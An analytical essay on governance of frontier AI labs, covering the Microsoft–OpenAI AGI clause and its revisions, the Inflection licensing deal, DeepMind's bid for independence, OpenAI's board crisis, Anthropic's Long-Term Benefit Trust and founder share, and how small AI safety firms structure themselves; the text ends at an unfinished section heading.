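Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing and thought building a product to earn it would change its focus, so it planned to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead. Willison (2026) follows OpenAI's wording from there in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

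More terms became public in 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that each of Microsoft's three investments, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, included rights to technology.

| Date | What Microsoft could use | Until when | What would end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Some "pre-AGI technologies" | Not announced | AGI |
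| September 2020 | One language model, GPT-3, under an exclusive licence | Not announced | Nothing announced |
| 2021 and 2023 | OpenAI's technology and know-how, under an exclusive licence, though OpenAI could sell its technology too | 2030, by later accounts | AGI |
| October 2025 | Models and products, including any made after AGI, but not consumer hardware | Through 2032 | Nothing, though AGI would end exclusivity |
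| October 2025 | Confidential research methods | Through 2030 | AGI, once an expert panel had verified it |
| April 2026, now in force | Models and products, under a non-exclusive licence | Through 2032 | Nothing linked to AGI |

In the October 2025 terms, OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop its models, and included models meant only for research or internal use. The weights, architecture and code for running and fine-tuning its other models fell outside this category, so Microsoft kept its rights to those for longer.

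On a plain reading, these terms therefore gave Microsoft rights even to models that OpenAI had decided not to release. Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever came first, a mission body that thought a model was too dangerous to launch could not have relied on keeping it inside the company to contain the danger.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, and a joint statement published by Microsoft said that the licence and the definition of AGI were unchanged. Microsoft later feared that OpenAI would breach their contract by selling products through Amazon's cloud, as OpenAI wanted to do, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder summarised.

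The companies amended the agreement on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally launch on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean the AGI clause no longer applies.

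The announcement doesn't mention research methods. But according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, OpenAI described a "wind-down process" under which it would stop transferring frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. Once that process is complete, OpenAI can probably keep an unreleased model to itself, which would be a real gain for the mission. According to the same report, Microsoft keeps a licence after 2032, but the companies' own wording, "through 2032", is better evidence of how long the licence lasts.

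The April terms still appear to be in force. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) treated them as current in late October, as did the German stock-market report *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) on 30 November.

### Why OpenAI excluded AGI

The profit cap limited Microsoft's returns but not its use of the technology, so OpenAI needed the exclusion to stop Microsoft from running the AGI itself. Willison quotes the financial columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined the board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye" and getting on with benefiting humanity.

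It also let OpenAI take money early without deciding who should control a technology that did not yet exist. Its board could decide that later, when it knew what the company had built.

The exclusion had a gap even if everyone agreed on what AGI was. AGI is unlikely to arrive in one jump, so Microsoft would probably have had a model only slightly less capable, some of the know-how behind it, and enough computing power to continue the work. The earlier terms evidently restricted this, because the October 2025 announcement said Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently. The new terms limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. But OpenAI described the limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have constrained Microsoft at first.

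### Why the definition caused trouble

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could argue for years about whether a system meets this definition. They might measure "most" work by jobs, hours or wages, and disagree about a system that could do the work but that no employer had yet trusted with it. This vagueness does little harm in a charter, but once the definition was used in a contract, each side had a financial reason to prefer a different answer.

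Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft when the panel verified AGI. Infobae puts the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. At that rate, on annual revenue of $50 billion, verifying AGI a year earlier would have let OpenAI keep $10 billion that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft.

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. But OpenAI had reasons to wait, because Microsoft supplied much of its computing and would probably have challenged a declaration in court. Even a board that sincerely believed it had built AGI would have struggled to convince others that it wasn't just trying to get out of its contract with Microsoft.

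The companies reportedly tried to make the definition more concrete in 2023 by adding a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites The Information's finding that AGI would also have to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Willison quotes a slightly looser version, which requires only that systems have the *ability* to generate the maximum profits that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Microsoft would therefore lose access only once the technology could earn enough to pay its early investors in full.

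This is a sensible request from an investor, but it removes much of the protection for the mission. A system might be able to help design weapons, or do most of a lab's research, long before it could earn $100 billion. A lab that held such a system back for safety reasons would also have less revenue to show that it had passed the test. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If the reported 20% annual growth in investors' caps also applied to this total, the threshold would have reached about $250 billion after five years.

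It is unclear how the financial test fitted with OpenAI's power to declare AGI by itself. The contract may have had two thresholds with different consequences. The recapitalisation of October 2025 removed the profit caps, so a test based on investors' maximum profits now makes little sense. The companies never published a replacement.

An independent expert panel was supposed to settle disputes over AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not said what criteria the panel would use or who would sit on it. As announced, the panel would only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI made no declaration, Microsoft's rights to research would have continued until 2030. The arrangement lasted six months, and neither company announced that the panel had met.

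### What OpenAI gave up

Suppose OpenAI builds AGI at the end of 2028. Under the terms before October 2025, Microsoft would have had no right to it. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could have used it for four years. But it would have lost its exclusivity and, once the panel agreed that it was AGI, its revenue share and its rights to research methods. Under the current terms, Microsoft can also use the AGI for four years, and it collects its revenue share through 2030 unless the payments reach their cap first.

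If AGI arrives in 2034 instead, Microsoft has no licence to it under any of these versions. The change therefore matters only if AGI arrives before the end of 2032, but a mission body would also have the least time to prepare in that case.

"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in the report carried by The Irish Times. In exchange, OpenAI could go ahead with a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, but the operating company received most of that benefit. The Foundation gained only indirectly, as a shareholder and through any wider access it can now arrange, and it lost a power that no investor had been able to override.

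That power's value is hard to judge. No board ever used it, and by 2025 it was probably more useful for bargaining than for protecting anyone. Removing it also took away a reason to argue in bad faith about what AI systems can do. My main criticism is that nothing replaced it. Under the October 2025 terms, models made after AGI would have "appropriate safety guardrails", but the terms didn't define these or specify who would decide whether they were appropriate. The April announcement doesn't mention them.

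Enforcing any guardrails would have taken staff, and the commercial partner had far more than the nonprofit. Nadella testified that Microsoft gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten people OpenAI employs, which would be 500 at a company of 5,000. Microsoft also gained a say in "major decisions" that affected its ability to sell the technology. By contrast, The Next Web reported that Nadella was not aware of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026.

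Nadella summed up Microsoft's position in a 2023 magazine interview: "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." The American Bazaar reported that he later explained in court that he meant to reassure customers after the board dismissed Sam Altman. That explanation is believable, but the remark could reassure customers only because Microsoft's rights did not depend on what OpenAI's board did next. Microsoft had also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff that week, so it could plausibly have continued with both the technology and the people.

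### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022 as a public-benefit corporation to build "personal AI for everyone". Its main product was a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 staff. Microsoft agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring, according to SCMP's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

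Much of the money went to investors, as it would have in a sale. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reported that Inflection used the licence fee to pay some of its investors. According to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, investors in the first major round were due 1.5 times their investment, and those in a later $1.3 billion round were due 1.1 times.

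But nobody bought Inflection. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that Microsoft did not want the deal to look like an acquisition. Microsoft also had little use for the company itself, and told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it wasn't interested in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

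Unlike a merger, a non-exclusive licence usually needs no shareholder vote, because the company still owns everything it owned before. Employees also don't need anyone's permission to resign. Inflection's directors still had a public benefit corporation's balancing duty when they approved the licence and the waiver of claims against Microsoft, but the shareholders who could have enforced that duty were about to make a profit. Inflection's equity holders also signed the waiver.

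In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA reasoned that a team with the relevant know-how can count as a business even if no other assets come with it. The team and the licence together let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI, so the CMA treated the deal as a merger. It cleared the merger mainly because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few users and put little pressure on competitors. Merger law can therefore apply to this kind of deal, but the CMA was testing for harm to competition and had no reason to consider whether Inflection had kept to its purpose.

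The deal may not have harmed Inflection's purpose. Pi was struggling to attract users, and Microsoft could give the team far more resources than Inflection could. Someone who cared only about bringing personal AI to everyone might well have approved. But the PBC form appears to have made no difference, and a foundation with a veto over mergers and sales could not have blocked the deal, because it was neither.

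Inflection could have withheld the licence and the waiver. Without them, the people who moved would have risked a lawsuit whenever they used Inflection's code or secrets at Microsoft, which is presumably part of why Microsoft paid for both. If Inflection had needed a mission body's consent to sign either document, that body could have asked for safety commitments or part of the fee. Refusing outright would have been unwise, because most of the staff might have left anyway, leaving Inflection with neither the team nor the money.

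Larger deals have since followed a similar pattern. In July 2025, Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, a coding startup, and hired its chief executive and some of its staff.

### What to look for in a partner's contract

A non-exclusive licence can be just as hard to withdraw as an exclusive one, which matters to a mission body because it needs to know whether it can make the partner stop. Competition regulators mostly want to know whether other companies can still do business with the lab, so they often consider non-exclusive agreements harmless. Weil, a law firm, notes that the CMA gave particular weight to the fact that Google's supply and distribution agreements with Anthropic were non-exclusive when it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy.

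A reviewer should check how much the licence covers. Microsoft's 2020 licence was for one named model, so its consequences were fairly easy to predict. A licence to "all models" through a certain year covers systems that nobody has tested yet, and may include ones the lab never intended to release. Licensing models one at a time, with the mission body's consent for each, is safer, though a partner will pay less for this. The reviewer should also check whether the partner receives the weights or only access through the lab's servers.

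The next thing to check is what happens when control changes, and there are several cases to consider:

- If another company buys the partner, the licence could pass to a new owner that the mission body would never have chosen.
- If another company buys the lab, the partner will probably keep its rights, so the mission body can't rely on the buyer to end them.
- If the mission body takes over the lab's technology after a breach, it may find that the partner can still run the same models.

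The last case is easy to miss because the mission body's rights and the partner's licence are usually in different contracts. If the mission body owns the models and licenses them to the company, it should forbid the company from granting rights that outlast the company's own licence. This restriction matters more under US bankruptcy law, because the rule that lets a mission body keep using licensed technology after a lab fails also lets a commercial partner do so.

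A partner can be free to hire the lab's staff because the lab has waived its claims, as Inflection did, or because the partner never promised not to recruit them. Courts in some places, especially California, are reluctant to enforce limits on hiring, so such a promise may give the lab little protection. The lab's trade secrets usually give it more leverage, but a partner with a broad licence to research methods can hire the researchers without worrying about those secrets. If the partner also has the right to place its own employees inside the lab, it can learn whom to hire.

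Each of these terms is fairly ordinary, and a lab may have good commercial reasons to accept any of them. The danger comes from combining them, so a reviewer should ask whether the partner could carry on if the lab closed tomorrow. If it could, the mission body has little power to stop it, whatever the lab's charter requires. The time to fix this is before the lab signs its first large licence, because a partner that already has the rights will expect something in return for giving them up, as Microsoft did when it surrendered exclusivity.

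## Deciding who appoints and removes the board

A lab's contracts with its partners don't cover most of what it does. Managers decide when to launch a model, how long to test it and how much computing power to give safety research, and they answer to the directors. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to keep investors from choosing those directors.

| | DeepMind, as its founders proposed | OpenAI, now | Anthropic, now |
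|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | Three seats each for insiders, Alphabet and independents | The OpenAI Foundation fills every seat | The trust fills four of seven seats, and a vote that the founders control fills the rest |
| Who can remove them | Google kept this power as owner | The Foundation, at any time | The trust can remove the four it chose |
| Who can rewrite the rules | Google kept this power too | The Foundation, after notifying two attorneys general | Commentators disagree |
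| What the overseer learns | Independents would have sat on the board itself | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board | The trust gets advance notice of certain actions |

### DeepMind's plan for independence from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Google could then appoint whomever it liked to DeepMind's board, so the founders relied on a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any AGI DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or named the panel's members. The panel's main power depended on DeepMind reaching AGI, so the agreement raised the same problem as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which was how to define AGI.

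The panel also had trouble with conflicts of interest. Parmy Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX that Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended. By the end of that year, Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, with Hoffman as a backer. Overseers need to know a lab's plans to be useful, so a lab should find out what else they are likely to do with that information.

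Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* describes the founders' next proposal, a board with three DeepMind insiders, three people from Alphabet and three independents. Decisions would have needed five votes, so if the insiders and Alphabet's members disagreed, either side would have needed at least two of the independents to win. Control of the board would eventually have depended on who chose the independents' successors.

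The founders also wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", a form they invented for a business that would serve the world as well as its owner. Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support the effort. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $610 million) in 2019, so at that rate the pledge would have covered less than two years of losses, even if none of it had gone to buying Google's shares.

Google rejected the proposal. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Hassabis had told staff the talks were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research. Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. It had recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, and under the proposal it would have kept paying for a lab whose board could outvote it six to three.

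DeepMind's founders had much more bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but could not take the company with them.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal independence that DeepMind's founders had wanted. It governed the nonprofit at the top of the company, its members chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out. Three of the six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

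On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave Microsoft almost no warning.

Brockman resigned the same day. Over the next few days, investors pressed for Altman's return, while Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Meanwhile, the board appointed two interim chief executives in succession.

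Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Only D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers.

The board's legal powers were never in doubt, but it lacked a successor whom the staff would accept and an explanation that might have persuaded them. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's summary, the review also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

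The directors had also depended on Altman for information. Toner said in 2024 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. If that is right, the board did not know beforehand about the company's most important product launch. Directors in that position may come to distrust a chief executive without being able to prove much to anyone else, and this is roughly what happened at OpenAI.

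This is one case, and the board handled it badly. A board might have kept more of its staff if it could show them the test results for a dangerous model. But an overseer should assume that employees with valuable shares and an offer from a rival will be hard to persuade, and should have a replacement ready before it acts.

### OpenAI's present rules

The OpenAI Foundation now controls the operating company through Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.) The Foundation can use this right without the consent of Microsoft or any other shareholder. It could also agree to give up the right, after the required notice to the two attorneys general.

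The main weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company board they oversee, so the Foundation cannot replace that board unless some of them vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the current settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

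One advantage of an overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings should know much more about it than a separate board would. Lack of information was one of the old board's main problems. OpenAI has tried to get some of this benefit without the conflict. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, sit only on that board but may observe the company's meetings without voting. The other Foundation directors all appear to sit on both boards.

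Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. This is the clearest power to stop a launch at any of the three labs, because the committee can use it without replacing a director or dismissing a manager.

The power has an effect only if the committee uses it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee does nothing, the launch goes ahead. The committee would have more power if each major launch needed its approval, because managers would have to bring it the evidence and wait for an answer. That would also slow down safe launches, which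 is presumably why few companies would volunteer for it.

OpenAI's charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against profit, when they decide safety and security questions. Suppose delaying a model would cost OpenAI $3 billion. The directors should ignore that loss if the delay is a safety decision, but may consider it if they are deciding when to launch a product.

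Many decisions involve both safety and business. If managers move half of the safety team's computing power to a new product, they can call it a budget decision, and the stricter duty may never apply. The charter would be stronger if it gave Kolter's committee authority to decide what counts as a safety question. Even then, only the Foundation or another very large shareholder could enforce the duty.

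### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic separated its overseers from its board more fully than OpenAI did. Members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and do not sit on its board. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office in October:

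- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, who joined in October.

A fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. The Standard reported that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto.

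The trust is less powerful than outsiders often suggest. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), for example, says that the trust can stop the company's decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees cannot stop a launch or dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they chose to do it, or replace them with directors who would.

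This takes longer than an order from OpenAI's safety committee. It also requires the trust to keep its board seats filled, which it has not always done. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston says the trust gained its board majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its appointees, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

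Directors chosen by the trust therefore held three of the six filled board seats for at least four months. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive normally broke ties, so if the board had split evenly over a dangerous model during that time, Amodei would have decided.

Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats, so whoever gives the approval can keep the trust from choosing a majority of the board. That clause is worth checking in the prospectus before relying on the figure of four out of seven.

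The trustees may also find it hard to judge what they learn. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. But none of the four trustees is an AI researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." When Anthropic filed for its listing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's overseers have more technical expertise, because Kolter and Christiano both work on AI.

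Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier also saw nothing in the prospectus that expressly required managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. A trustee who wanted to stop a launch might therefore have to find out about it first and then persuade the directors to take over the decision.

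### How the founders' 50.1% works

Anthropic's public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Amazon and Google, two of its largest outside owners, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Amazon has 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, for a total of 28%.

The founders' control comes from a single Class F share held by a company called Founder LLC. As Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, the share's voting power is a proportion of the total rather than a fixed number of votes, so selling more stock can never dilute it. If ten billion Class A shares could vote, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another five billion Class A shares, it would carry about 15.06 billion.

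The seven co-founders have one vote each in deciding how Founder LLC votes, so Amodei cannot direct its vote alone. Four founders are enough on most matters, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, although some decisions need more. If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the split among the Class A votes. This rule matters mainly when a founder abstains or leaves, because seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority. For example, if six founders split three to three and 70% of the Class A votes are cast for a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes are cast for it too, and the public shareholders have in effect decided.

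The founders can keep this power after giving away nearly all of their wealth. Financial Express lists holdings that total about 10% of Anthropic's stock. If the founders keep their promise to give away 80%, they will have about 2% of the stock and still direct 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg reports that each founder could give away 98% and still have a say.

Class E, the employees' stock, carries votes only on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". According to thezvi, these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged $10 million in stock would therefore have about ten times as many votes as one who has pledged $1 million, and an employee who has pledged nothing would have few or none.

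### What happens as founders leave

Founder control has no end date. It depends on how many founders remain in Founder LLC, and as that number falls, fewer people can direct the vote.

| Founders remaining | Founders needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

Two people could therefore direct most of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If the number stays below three for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing after a further 450 days. Libnanews adds that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

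The Class E shares end when the Class F share does. The trust keeps its four seats, and Class A shareholders elect the other three directors and decide general matters alone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year. The Standard notes that companies once widely used this method against hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, it would give the trust time to respond if a new investor bought a large share of the votes.

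The trust will be strongest after most of Anthropic's founders have gone. But the founders, like those of other labs, expect AI to become extremely powerful fairly soon. If they are right, the most important decisions will probably come while they still control the general vote.

### Who can end the trust's powers

According to thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. This is the most important claim about the new structure and the hardest to confirm. If it is correct, the trust can check management only as long as the founders and employees allow it.

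Anthropic's history offers some support for the claim. When the company introduced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A vote of founders and employees could be the successor to those provisions. Such a vote would also explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that votes only on a few special matters.

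The charter that Anthropic used just before the listing had no such override, according to loops. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The final prospectus also gives Class T its own conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews, which doesn't specify them.

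Under Delaware law, shareholders probably could not abolish the trust's rights by a simple vote. The board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust chooses most of the board. A class of stock also normally votes separately on an amendment that would damage its special rights, so the trust, as the only holder of Class T, could block the change. The founders' 50.1% would not remove either obstacle, even with the employees' votes added.

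Founders and employees could overrule the trust only if an existing document allowed it. The charter might let a joint vote of Classes E and F convert or cancel the Class T share without a charter amendment. The trust agreement might let someone replace the trustees or change their duties without their consent. A merger might also work, because Delaware's separate class vote does not automatically cover mergers, but the board would have to approve it first.

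The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Settling it would require checking whether the charter has a conversion clause and whether the trust agreement has an amendment clause. It would also help to know what majority of employees that clause requires.

A joint vote would limit the founders, since they could not act without the staff. But employees are not neutral judges of a dispute between an overseer and a chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may be more independent, especially if the votes go mostly to people who have pledged a lot to charity, but they would still be voting on the supervision of their own managers.

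### Protection from markets, or a weaker check

Anthropic's first confidential draft contained no founder share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company later prepared, before its listing, to give its leaders extra votes for the first time to insulate them from outside shareholders.

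The argument in favour is that public investors may demand faster growth than is safe, and that people who have spent years on the mission are better placed to refuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's view that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have stayed together for more than five years, and a group of seven is less likely than a single controlling founder, such as Musk at SpaceX, to act on one person's whim.

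The timing was also sensible, because founders who try to add special votes after a listing can expect shareholders to sue, as Cloudflare's founders have found in Delaware. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November could read the terms before buying.

Supporters of founder control can also cite stock returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter for technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control need not deter investors. The figures don't measure safety, and they are weak evidence that founder control caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes.

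The trust already gave Anthropic much of the protection that the founders wanted, so the Class F share adds less than it would if the board were otherwise unprotected. Public shareholders could not have replaced a majority of the board while the trust held four of its seven seats, and could not have forced a merger without the board's approval. The Class F share adds control of the other three seats, of shareholder proposals and of the shareholders' vote on a merger. This control is still useful because three hostile directors could see confidential plans and make it harder for the board to work, and shareholders might reject a sale that would be good for the mission but pay them less.

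The founders' vote also does not protect Anthropic from pressure by those it owes money. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, that nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and that several of its suppliers are also investors. Google still offers $10 billion of further financing, subject to conditions. Zinner adds that the rights suppliers hold under such arrangements are not evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company. Still, a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars a year will be under pressure to sell more, whoever elects its directors.

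A stronger objection from critics is that the new share gives the general vote to Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive and president, although the trust exists partly to check them. The arrangement also has no required review date. Some of the pressure the share removes might also have favoured safety. Founder control at Meta let the company resist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports.

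How much this matters depends mostly on whether the founders can overrule the trust. If they can, the trustees are closer to influential advisers, and the public relies on the founders to keep accepting their advice. Otherwise, the trustees can still replace a chief executive who takes reckless risks, and the Class F share mainly keeps other investors out.

A new lab could keep most of the protection while giving its founders less power. It could limit the founders' special vote to mergers, changes to the charter and directors nominated by outside investors. That vote could lapse every five years unless the trustees renew it. The charter could also bar founders and employees from voting to reduce the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

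## A worked design for a small AI safety company

Small AI safety organisations also have to choose a structure, usually with few staff and little money for lawyers. Several have chosen to raise investment since 2022, and they have handled their technology in very similar ways.

### What small safety organisations have done

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022. The company works on getting AI systems to apply human values sensibly in situations their training did not cover. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* calls it a benefit corporation. UK law has no direct counterpart to Delaware's PBC statute, so an outsider would have to read the company's articles of association to see what that label requires. In *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong (2022) wrote that the founders planned to start by selling "alignment as a service" for fairly limited AI systems.

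Gorman explained in Armstrong's question-and-answer session, *We’re Aligned AI, AMA*, why they had not set up a charity. Large labs might adopt good safety research on their own, but Gorman wanted a way to reach everybody else who builds AI. A company could also attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate their earnings. The methods Gorman helped develop have become the company's patents and products, according to EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*. One reader of Armstrong's announcement liked the general approach but was slightly worried that immediate commercial problems would distract the team from the dangers of more advanced AI.

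Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, had built Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023 Ought announced that it had sold its IP to a new PBC, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there. According to Ought (2023), three directors with no conflicting interest in the new company made the decision, with help from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. The new company raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

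Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, although it might resume work if the company paid out profits. Ought did not announce the price of the IP or any right to take the technology back. ProPublica's *Ought Inc* lists total assets of only $1.96 million for 2024, so the stake was probably small or recorded well below what investors would pay for it.

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, made a similar move in January 2026. It had been working under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. According to Apollo Research (2026), the new PBC bought the IP it wanted from the nonprofit at an outside firm's valuation. The company also reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may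 put the mission first. These directors would hold a third of the votes either way, so they could not win a disagreement alone.

Luthien, a startup with two founders, decided to become a PBC in 2026, partly because it had joined an incubator that accepts only for-profit companies. Its founders assigned their inventions directly to the PBC when they incorporated it, so it had no IP to buy from the nonprofit. Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a mission director, but the company has put off filling the seat and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders will keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company.

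In all four cases the company owns the technology. This is the simplest arrangement for investors, but it means any charity involved has to rely on shares, board seats or goodwill.

### The argument over for-profit safety work

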